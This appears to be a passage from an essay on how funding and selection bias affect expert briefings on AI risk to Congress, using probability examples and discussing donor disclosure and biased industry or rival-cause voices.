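Accurate briefings on AI could still mislead a congressional office if nearly all of them were about catastrophe. Checking each premise would not reveal the problem, because the problem would be what the advisers left out. This is the critics' best argument, and it holds even if the risk of catastrophe is real. To support it, they would need to show that the office's other sources did not cover what the advisers omitted.

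Disclosure matters whether or not an adviser's argument is sound, because the office also needs to know who chose the adviser. Suppose the listener in the earlier example knows that half of all advisers were chosen for concern, but not which half. A warning from any of them should then raise the estimate from 10% to about 15%. That increase is slightly too large for an adviser chosen for concern and far too small for an independent one, whose warning should have raised the estimate to 28%. Independent advisers would therefore gain the most from disclosure.

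Disclosure also has to be usable. *Industry-funded research and publishing independence* (2015) considers a proposal to judge industry funding by whether researchers remain free to publish unfavourable findings, but objects that the public can't check this if the findings are in journals that charge about $30 an article. A Senate form that names an intermediary but not the original donor has a similar defect.

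Some listeners will overreact to disclosure and treat a donor's name as a refutation, while others may react too little. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants who played researchers behaved largely as theory predicted, but those who evaluated the researchers' evidence did not. Disclosure therefore doesn't guarantee that people will make the right correction for a donor, though they can't make any correction if they don't know about the donor.

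### Industry and rival causes

People who play down the risk have funders too, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose an investor in AI picks an adviser who has a 95% chance of calling the risk negligible if it is negligible, and an 80% chance if it isn't. When this adviser calls the risk negligible, a listener who saw a 10% chance that it wasn't should lower that estimate to about 9%. The same reassurance from the independent adviser would lower it to 4%.

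Here too, the funding does not refute the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within legal limits. Readers may suspect the owners of serving their own interests, but the studies could still be sound.

Andreessen Horowitz warned the House of Lords about a cartel. Its investments in AI are likewise a good reason not to take that warning on trust, but anyone can test part of it by reading a safety law to see whether it applies to small companies.

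It can be hard to tell which way a company is biased. An AI executive who warns of catastrophe may be inviting regulation that would cost the company money, or advertising how powerful its products are. A listener who cannot tell which effect is stronger doesn't know how much to discount the warning.

Groups with rival causes also have interests at stake. A group that campaigns against discrimination by algorithms competes with AI safety groups for grants and attention, so it has a reason to call the risk of AI catastrophe a distraction. AlgorithmWatch is in roughly this position, but readers can check its objection to longtermist arithmetic by doing the calculations themselves.

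In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do if all the experts may have biases or interests, and suggests that this is usual. Ignoring all of them would leave laypeople with what they already believed, which may come partly from headlines or party loyalty. It is better to look for points on which people with opposing interests agree, because a single funder's money is unlikely to explain the agreement. For example, Arvind Narayanan, a sceptic about rapid change, and the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* both support some way of restraining AI that builds other AI.
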